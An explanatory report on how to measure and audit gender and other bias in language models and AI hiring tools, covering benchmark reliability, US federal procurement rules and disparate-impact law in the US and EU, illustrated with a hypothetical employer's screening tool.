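*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three abstract tests of gender and occupation with three tasks closer to real use: writing bedtime stories, user personas and English-learning exercises. Of seven models, the least biased on the abstract tests was the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. The models are now old, and the writing tasks were simulations, so the study doesn't measure disparities among real users. But its results suggest that a good benchmark score may not carry over to a buyer's own task.

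Different benchmarks also rank models differently. Guey and colleagues measured the agreement between eight tests of gender bias using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every test produces the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.07, no better than chance. For example, Mistral Large had no measurable preference in the hiring test, the best result of the nine models that answered. But it had the most stereotyped results of all ten models in two other tests, one on free descriptions of people and one on whom a pronoun refers to.

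Guey and colleagues think the rankings disagree because the tests measure different things, which seems plausible given that the direction of bias changed with the format. Leading models might also be too similar to rank, but the rankings still didn't agree when the team tested six weaker models with larger differences in ability. However, they rebuilt the tests themselves, with only 12 to 40 questions each, and with nine models they could have missed weak agreement. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods produced different rankings.

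Small question sets make even a single test's ranking unstable. Reliability here is the correlation between the scores from two halves of the questions, adjusted for the full length of the test. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from $r$ to a target $r^*$:

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

The hiring test had 12 questions and a reliability of 0.56. Reaching 0.8 would take about 38 questions, or 3.2 times as many. The test that used free descriptions of people would need about 248 questions instead of 40. These estimates are rough because the reliabilities are uncertain. Longer tests cost little compared with buying the wrong system, and they would make each test's ranking more consistent, but would not make different tests agree.

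A model's measured bias also depends on how the question is worded. Gan and colleagues presented 200 stereotyped statements to eight models, wording the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17% of the combinations of model and statement. Some of this was random variation, since 6.3% of combinations changed when the researchers sent the same wording three times, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings. A model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 points across the wordings. Changing the task format, for example from agreeing with a statement to completing a sentence, reversed the order of nine of the 28 pairs of models.

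Some changes to a prompt have only a small effect. *Lost in Translation* (2026) preceded each test item with a sentence stating that common stereotypes are true. This raised the English bias scores of all ten models, but only by 0.013 on average. A neutral sentence changed the scores by less than 0.003. The test measured the probability each model assigned to different continuations of a text, so it may be less sensitive to instructions than a test that asks for an answer.

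An auditor can reduce the effect of wording without collecting more answers. In simulations by Gan and colleagues, an audit that used 200 answers to a single template missed the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 points. Spreading 200 answers randomly across templates and statements cut the error to 1.9 points. Random spreading suits a chatbot that people use in many ways. If the employer's tool always sends the same instruction, the auditor should test that instruction, since an average over wordings nobody uses would be less relevant.

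### The US government's test of "bias"

US federal agencies now have to consider a kind of bias that has little to do with protected groups. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set rules for buying language models on behalf of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum, known as M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". Contracts must require compliance with two principles:

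- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model is nonpartisan and doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

A model that gave women lower salary estimates could arguably satisfy both.

Under M-26-04, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. The summary often includes benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't require a bias test at this level. For uses that need more scrutiny, an agency can request the vendor's bias results and methods. The memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics.

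M-26-04 doesn't specify a metric, set of prompts or pass mark, and doesn't define an ideological dogma. Suppose an agency asks a model for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against. If one essay cites more studies, the model may be biased, or there may be more studies on that side. Two competent testers could disagree about the same essays, because one might take neutrality to require equal treatment while the other might take truth-seeking to require following the evidence.

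Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has a model contract clause that goes beyond the memo's minimum. Contractors must test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if they don't fix a breach. But it is unclear who writes the test questions, because the clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

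The Pentagon issued templates for its contracts on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. Different offices could therefore ask for different evidence about the same model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, revised its proposed requirements for contractors. A March draft asked them to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, and a June draft told them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors objected that they often resell or build on another company's model. An industry coalition wrote that its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality",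 as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The version that took effect on 19 October drops most references to the principles. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias. The government can run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Government testing would reduce reliance on vendors' figures, but a vendor could check a bad result only if it knew the prompts and the scoring rule.

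Supporters see the memo as a practical start. Jose Arrieta, a former federal technology executive quoted by Federal News Network, welcomed it as a way to require "truth, provenance, and accountability" in contracts without banning models. He also asked how agencies would audit a model without an explicit audit policy.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the memo's aim but objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also notes that the summary document for xAI's Grok 4.1 model doesn't contain the word "bias". The objection to self-evaluation matters more to an auditor, because the memo doesn't require an independent test or enough information to repeat the vendor's test.

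Lawyers quoted in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) worry about the political use of vague terms. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test for bias but says "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, says GSA's changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. A published test would help with both concerns, although people would still argue about which topics to include.

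Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more specific test in late 2025. Anthropic's test sends the model pairs of requests on a disputed topic, one from each political side, and a scoring model compares the two answers. OpenAI's test uses questions whose wording ranges from neutral to politically charged, and a scoring model checks each answer for faults such as one-sided coverage. A model that gave both sides equally one-sided answers could look even-handed in Anthropic's comparison but do badly on OpenAI's test. Either test would give an agency more to examine than the memo's minimum, but each company chose the questions and scoring rules used to test its own products.

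### A specification for a language model

The employer's metric specification needs several new entries before it can cover the CV summaries. The most important is a narrow outcome, such as whether the summary leaves out team leadership that the CV mentions. Two people can usually agree on that, even though there is no agreed answer to whether a summary is biased.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | A summary of up to 60 words, which a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview |
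| System | The model's dated version, the full instructions and the randomness setting, all the same as in live use |
| Test cases | 1,000 CVs that mention leadership, each in two versions with a man's and a woman's name and pronouns but otherwise identical |
| Control | A third version of 200 of these CVs, with a different man's name |
| Repeated runs | One summary per version, plus four more for each version of 100 of the CVs |
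| Outcome | Share of the 1,000 first-run summaries for each sex that leave out the leadership experience |
| Scoring | A named model and version, which receives the summaries without names or pronouns |
| Human check | Two people independently label 300 summaries, half from each sex, without seeing the scorer's labels |
| Refusals | Number for each sex, separate from the outcome |
| Result that triggers action | A gap of at least 3 percentage points that is significant under McNemar's test |

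Repeated runs show how much the text varies by chance, but they are a poor substitute for more CVs. Five summaries of the same CV resemble each other, so they carry less information than summaries of five different CVs. If $n$ CVs each have $r$ summaries, and $\rho$ is the correlation between summaries of the same CV, the results are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

$$\frac{n\,r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

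If 200 CVs are run five times each and runs on the same CV have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 summaries give only as much information as about 333 independent ones. The specification therefore uses 1,000 different CVs and repeats only some of them. If the name changes the outcome for 15% of those 1,000 CVs, chance will typically move the gap by about 1.2 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points would be statistically significant.

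The auditor should keep every prompt and answer, because the vendor may withdraw the model version and make an exact repeat impossible. The auditor should also run a new test whenever the scorer, the model or the model's instructions change. The auditor could publish some of the CVs as examples and keep the rest private so the vendor can't tune its model to them.

This specification would miss a model that mentions everyone's leadership but describes women's work less enthusiastically. The employer could add a second outcome for tone, though human labellers would probably disagree about it more often. Interviews are easier to count. Recruiters still decide whom to interview, so the employer can also compare interview rates for men and women before and after it introduces the summaries, calculating them as it would selection rates for any other tool.

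## From a measured disparity to a finding of harm or discrimination

The hypothetical employer now has an impact ratio of 0.69 that an auditor can recompute. An agency still needs to know how many people the disparity affects, what they lose, what causes it and whether the employer has a good reason for it. How much each answer matters depends on the law, which is changing quickly in the United States.

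### Counting the people affected

If the tool selected group B's applicants at group A's rate, it would recommend 90 of the 200 instead of 62, a shortfall of 28 (200 × 0.14). Based on the 95% confidence interval for the gap in selection rates, the shortfall is between about 14 and 42.

The count depends on the comparison. If the employer kept the shortlist at 512 people and recommended both groups at the same rate, group B would gain 23 places from group A. Reaching the four-fifths line would take ten more recommendations. Among qualified applicants there is no shortfall, because the tool passes over 20% of them in each group. An agency that publishes "28 people" should state the comparison it used.

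Even then, 28 is a number of recommendations and not yet a count of harms, because recruiters make the next decision. Suppose they interview a share $f$ of the people the tool recommends and a share $o$ of the people it doesn't, and treat both groups alike. Group B's shortfall in interviews is then

$$28 \times (f - o)$$

If recruiters interview 40% of recommended applicants and 5% of the others, group B gets about ten fewer interviews. If one interview in five leads to an offer, group B gets two fewer offers. If recruiters reviewed the other applications again and interviewed 20% of those applicants, the shortfall would drop to about six interviews. But if they still interviewed 5% of the others, and interviewed 40% of the recommended applicants in group A but only 30% of those in group B, the shortfall would grow to 16.

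The process that the tool replaced matters too. If recruiters used to shortlist 25% of group B, the group has gained 12 places under the tool, despite the ratio of 0.69. If they used to shortlist 40%, the group has lost 18. An employer can only make this comparison if it kept its old records, so an agency should ask for a baseline before a tool goes live.

Sometimes the measured event is itself the burden, as with a home visit, which no later decision can undo. In 2014 the Dutch student grants agency DUO made 1,570 home visits that found no misuse. Students with a non-European background received about 714 of them. At the rate for students of Dutch origin, they would have received about 240, roughly 475 fewer.

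### How people act on biased recommendations

Experiments give some reason to doubt that having a person make the final decision is much protection, though employers often point to this in response to a bad ratio.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no racial group, participants chose candidates of every group at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Because the researchers matched the candidates' qualifications, participants had little else to base their choice on, and nobody had to work with the person they chose. The 90% figure is therefore probably near the upper limit for real hiring.

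People may also respond to the same kind of score differently depending on whom it describes. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), online participants predicted defendants' risk with and without a risk tool. Using the tool led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. They also made worse predictions than the tool alone, even though they could see its scores.

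The wording of a biased system's advice can change how much the bias affects people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people descriptions of mental health emergencies and asked whether to send medical help or the police. When a biased system told them what to do, they chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as even across groups as they had been without advice. An employer might try the same change, for instance by having its hiring tool list relevant experience without adding "recommended". The study used written scenarios, though, so the employer would need to test the change with its own recruiters.

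Staff don't simply follow the software's output, as the DUO and OxRec cases showed. An auditor of the hiring tool should therefore calculate $f$ and $o$ separately for each group. If recruiters interview 40% of recommended applicants from group A and 30% from group B, changing the model won't fix the part of the disparity that comes from this difference.

### What caused the gap, and whether the job requires it

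US employment law divides the remaining questions into three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
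3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step requires separate figures for each component of the process. If an online questionnaire turns applicants away before the tool sees them, a single ratio for the whole process won't show whether the questionnaire or the tool caused the gap. A claimant who blames the wrong component can lose even if the overall disparity is real.

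For the hypothetical tool, a group's selection rate is 10% plus 0.7 times its share of qualified applicants. Group A's share is 20 points higher, which accounts for the entire 14-point gap in selection rates (0.7 × 20 = 14). Whether that gap amounts to harm or discrimination then depends on what the employer means by "qualified".

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Similarly, if an employer counts only people with a university degree as qualified, and the work doesn't need one, equal error rates in its hiring tool don't justify the requirement.

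The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 recognise three ways to show that a selection procedure is related to the job:

- **Criterion-related validity:** people who score higher do better on important parts of the work. For a CV scorer, the evidence might be a correlation between scores and later sales.
- **Content validity:** the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a driving test for a driver.
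- **Construct validity:** the test measures a trait, and the trait matters for the job. An employer that selects on a game about risk-taking would have to support both halves of that claim.

Correlation with managers' ratings is the easiest evidence to collect for a CV scorer, but it is also the most prone to error. If managers underrate group B, a tool that reproduces their ratings will appear to have excellent criterion-related validity. The auditor should ask for a measure of job performance that doesn't depend on the same managers, and for results by group, since a score can predict performance well overall but poorly for group B.

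### Searching for a less disparate alternative

Developers can usually build several models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that companies should have a duty to look for less discriminatory models. To find one, a developer might remove a feature, retrain the model to predict a different outcome, change the threshold for everyone, or add a penalty for disparity during training.

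Suppose the hypothetical employer's vendor tries two other versions on the same 1,200 applicants. One no longer lowers scores for gaps in employment. The other is trained with a strong penalty for disparity but doesn't use applicants' groups to score them.

| Version | Recommended (A and B) | Qualified people recommended | Overall accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 450 and 62 | 448 | 85.3% | 0.69 |
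| No penalty for employment gaps | 440 and 68 | 447 | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Trained to reduce the disparity | 430 and 72 | 434 | 83.8% | 0.84 |

The second version is almost as useful to the employer, finding one fewer qualified person and recommending three fewer unqualified ones. It still fails the four-fifths rule, but it can qualify as an alternative because it only has to be less disparate than the current practice. The third version passes the rule but misses 14 more qualified applicants. Whether that is "equally useful" depends on how much missing an applicant matters, and an employer with 434 good candidates for ten vacancies would have trouble arguing that it needed 448.

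A search can be rigged in either direction, so the order of the steps matters. The employer should first write down the tool's purpose, how it will measure usefulness, and how large a loss of usefulness it would accept. It should then compare the versions on applicants whose data trained none of them, choose one, and test that version again on new applicants. The last test is needed because the version that scores best in the comparison will usually have done so partly by luck. If 20 versions all have a true ratio of 0.69, and chance independently moves each measured ratio by about 0.05, the highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.78.

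To audit the search, an outsider needs a log of the usefulness and disparity of every version tried, including the rejected ones. The auditor re-runs a few entries, checks that the employer set its limits before seeing the results, and asks why the search stopped. The auditor should also try two or three obvious changes, such as deleting the feature most closely related to group membership. If a day's work turns up something like the second version, the vendor's search was not serious. No audit can prove that a better model doesn't exist, so the conclusion should be about how thorough the search was.

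The hardest part is agreeing on how much accuracy the developer should give up to reduce a disparity. The online lender Upstart let an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, look for less discriminatory versions of its credit model. When the arrangement ended in 2024, after years of cooperation and with the model available to both sides, they still disagreed about whether Upstart should adopt an alternative the monitor had found, given its effect on accuracy. An agency that doesn't set the acceptable loss before seeing the results should expect the same dispute.

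### The change in US federal law

Under the Uniform Guidelines, the hypothetical tool's 0.69 would normally lead enforcement agencies to ask for a validation study. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate-impact liability as a threat to equal treatment and merit. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement. The Justice Department tied its opinion of 9 June 2026 to the same order, according to Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026).

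In that opinion the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It accepts disparate-impact claims only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and it tightens each of the three steps:

- Employers only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.
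- Claimants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must point to specific facts when they first file.
- Claimants must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands.

The second version in the table shows how much the last rule matters. If the vendor charged $50,000 to retrain the model, the employer could say the alternative was more expensive and keep the current model.

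The opinion guides the federal government but doesn't bind the courts. *Griggs* is still a Supreme Court precedent, and Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII in 1991. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says the opinion "is not an obituary" for disparate-impact liability. But the opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could read Title VII the same way.

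The EEOC has stopped investigations based on disparate impact and is trying to rescind the guidelines. Its official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, but the commission had apparently not issued the rule by early December. Rescission would not end the guidelines for everyone, because four agencies adopted them jointly and the EEOC says its action would not affect the others' use of them. However, one of those agencies, OPM (the successor to the Civil Service Commission), has already removed references to the guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, where the Office of Legal Counsel also criticised its approach.

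### Workday and the states

With federal agencies withdrawing, most of the pressure on hiring tools comes from private lawsuits and state law. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by Workday, a software company, and was rejected every time. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

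Workday didn't hire anyone for these jobs, so the court has had to decide whether a vendor can be liable at all. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. She accepted that it could plausibly be the employers' "agent", because they had given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Dorrian's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let most of the disparate-impact claims continue. The case survived mainly because the law also recognizes claims that don't depend on intent.

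In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover those claims, because it expressly excludes age discrimination law on the grounds that the Constitution doesn't treat age like race. Workday argues instead that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact protection, and HR Dive reports that the full benches of two federal appeals courts have agreed. CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026) reports that the judge again refused to dismiss the central claims on 22 June 2026. These rulings concern whether the claims can proceed and don't establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

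Pooling also becomes a legal issue in a nationwide case, because the claimants need to show a practice common to all of Workday's customers, but the most reliable figures are for single positions.

State law can change quickly, as it did in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI, which included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the first law took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty and covers only automated tools used in "consequential decisions". It sets requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

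Colorado's replacement law is less favorable to vendors than it sounds, because it voids contract clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of such tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). Employers and vendors there will therefore both want to know which of them caused a disparity, and finding out requires the component-level figures described above.

Other states have kept outcome tests. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Under California rules from October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, and how well. The hypothetical employer could stop calculating its monthly ratio without objection from the EEOC, and then lack important evidence for its defense in a California court.

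### The European Union

European law has two layers. The older layer, a set of equality directives, prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Intent is not required. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directives set no fixed numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so a claimant can use a ratio of 0.69 as evidence, but it doesn't automatically establish a violation.

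The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and design the systems so that human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. Organisations that use these systems must choose relevant and representative input data where they control that data, and public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

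These rules apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Breaking them is not the same as discriminating. A provider could examine its data properly and still sell a tool that puts older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage, or skip the examination and happen to sell one that does not.

The table compares what each standard would require once an auditor has shown that the tool caused the gap.

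| Standard | What the employer must show | When an alternative counts against the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Evidence that the tool predicts or represents job performance | It is about as valid, with less adverse impact, and the employer is expected to look for one |
| Justice Department opinion | That the tool reasonably serves a valid business purpose | The claimant proves that it works just as well at no extra cost or burden |
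| EU equality law | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | It would achieve the aim with less disadvantage, so the current tool is hard to call necessary |

### The argument over outcome tests

The best argument against judging employers by outcomes is that it can lead them to discriminate to avoid legal trouble. The hypothetical employer could quickly raise its ratio to 0.80 by lowering the threshold for group B alone. That would mean treating applicants differently because of their race, which Title VII forbids. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government can't pressure employers into discrimination it couldn't lawfully carry out itself.

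In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact suit. This denied promotions, because of race, to people who had passed a job-related exam. The Supreme Court held that the city had broken the law because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

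Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that it is hard to find a real job qualification without a disparate impact on some group. If so, the burden falls on nearly every employer, and enforcers can choose almost any of them to pursue. The earlier arithmetic partly supports this argument, since even a perfect tool would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.60. The employer could defend such a tool at the second step, but a criterion-related study under the guidelines has 34 "essential" documentation requirements, and some employers will find it cheaper to adjust their selection rates.

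The case for outcome tests, however, is stronger for software than for human managers. A model has no intentions, and one trained on biased ratings can disadvantage a group even if nobody at the employer or the vendor meant it to. In the earlier example, such a model passed over 26 of group B's 60 qualified applicants, and the problem was visible only in the selection rates.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The long-standing legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that test still works when there is no explanation to examine. DUO's formula is an example of what happens when nobody compares outcomes.

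The two sides disagree more about whether the law should cover harm that nobody intended than about statistics. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparity can help prove intent, and that refusing a cost-free alternative is suspicious. That reasoning would catch an employer that knew about the second version in the table and rejected it for no reason, but it would miss an employer that never looked for an alternative. The Office's factual claim that outcome tests push employers towards racial balancing rests mainly on court cases, and the Office does not estimate how often this happens.

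The opinion also requires claimants to identify a less disparate alternative, which can't be found without comparing group outcomes. Yet the Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A cautious employer may decide it is safer not to search, which leaves the work to claimants who don't have the model. *Ricci* suggests a solution, because the Supreme Court said there that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. Dropping the penalty for employment gaps before the tool scores any live applicants, on the ground that it doesn't predict good work, is much easier to defend than changing the results afterwards.

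### Measurements that stay useful under either standard

A pass or fail on the four-fifths rule alone is now much less useful in federal enforcement, but most of the measurements behind it are still valuable because proving intent also requires evidence.

Selection rates by position, with confidence intervals, are the first step in a disparate-impact claim. They can also support a claim that an employer has a pattern of intentional discrimination, a use the Office of Legal Counsel explicitly accepts. Counterfactual tests may become more important because they check directly for different treatment. The rates at which recruiters follow and override recommendations may also become more important, since interviewing 40% of one group's recommended applicants and 30% of another's calls for an explanation under any of the three standards.

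An employer can show job-relatedness, under a strict or a lenient legal standard, with evidence that scores predict good work for each group separately. The log of alternatives also matters in all three legal systems, but an employer in the United States should involve a lawyer before it starts to search for them.

Bloomberg Government reports that the June opinion "isn't a free pass" to end statistical monitoring. In a lawsuit like the Workday case, a claimant who gets the decision log can calculate the ratio without the employer's help. An employer that had stopped measuring to avoid finding a disparity would then learn of its 0.69 ratio from the claimant's expert. It would have no validation study or record of alternatives, and the data would include several more years of rejected applicants.
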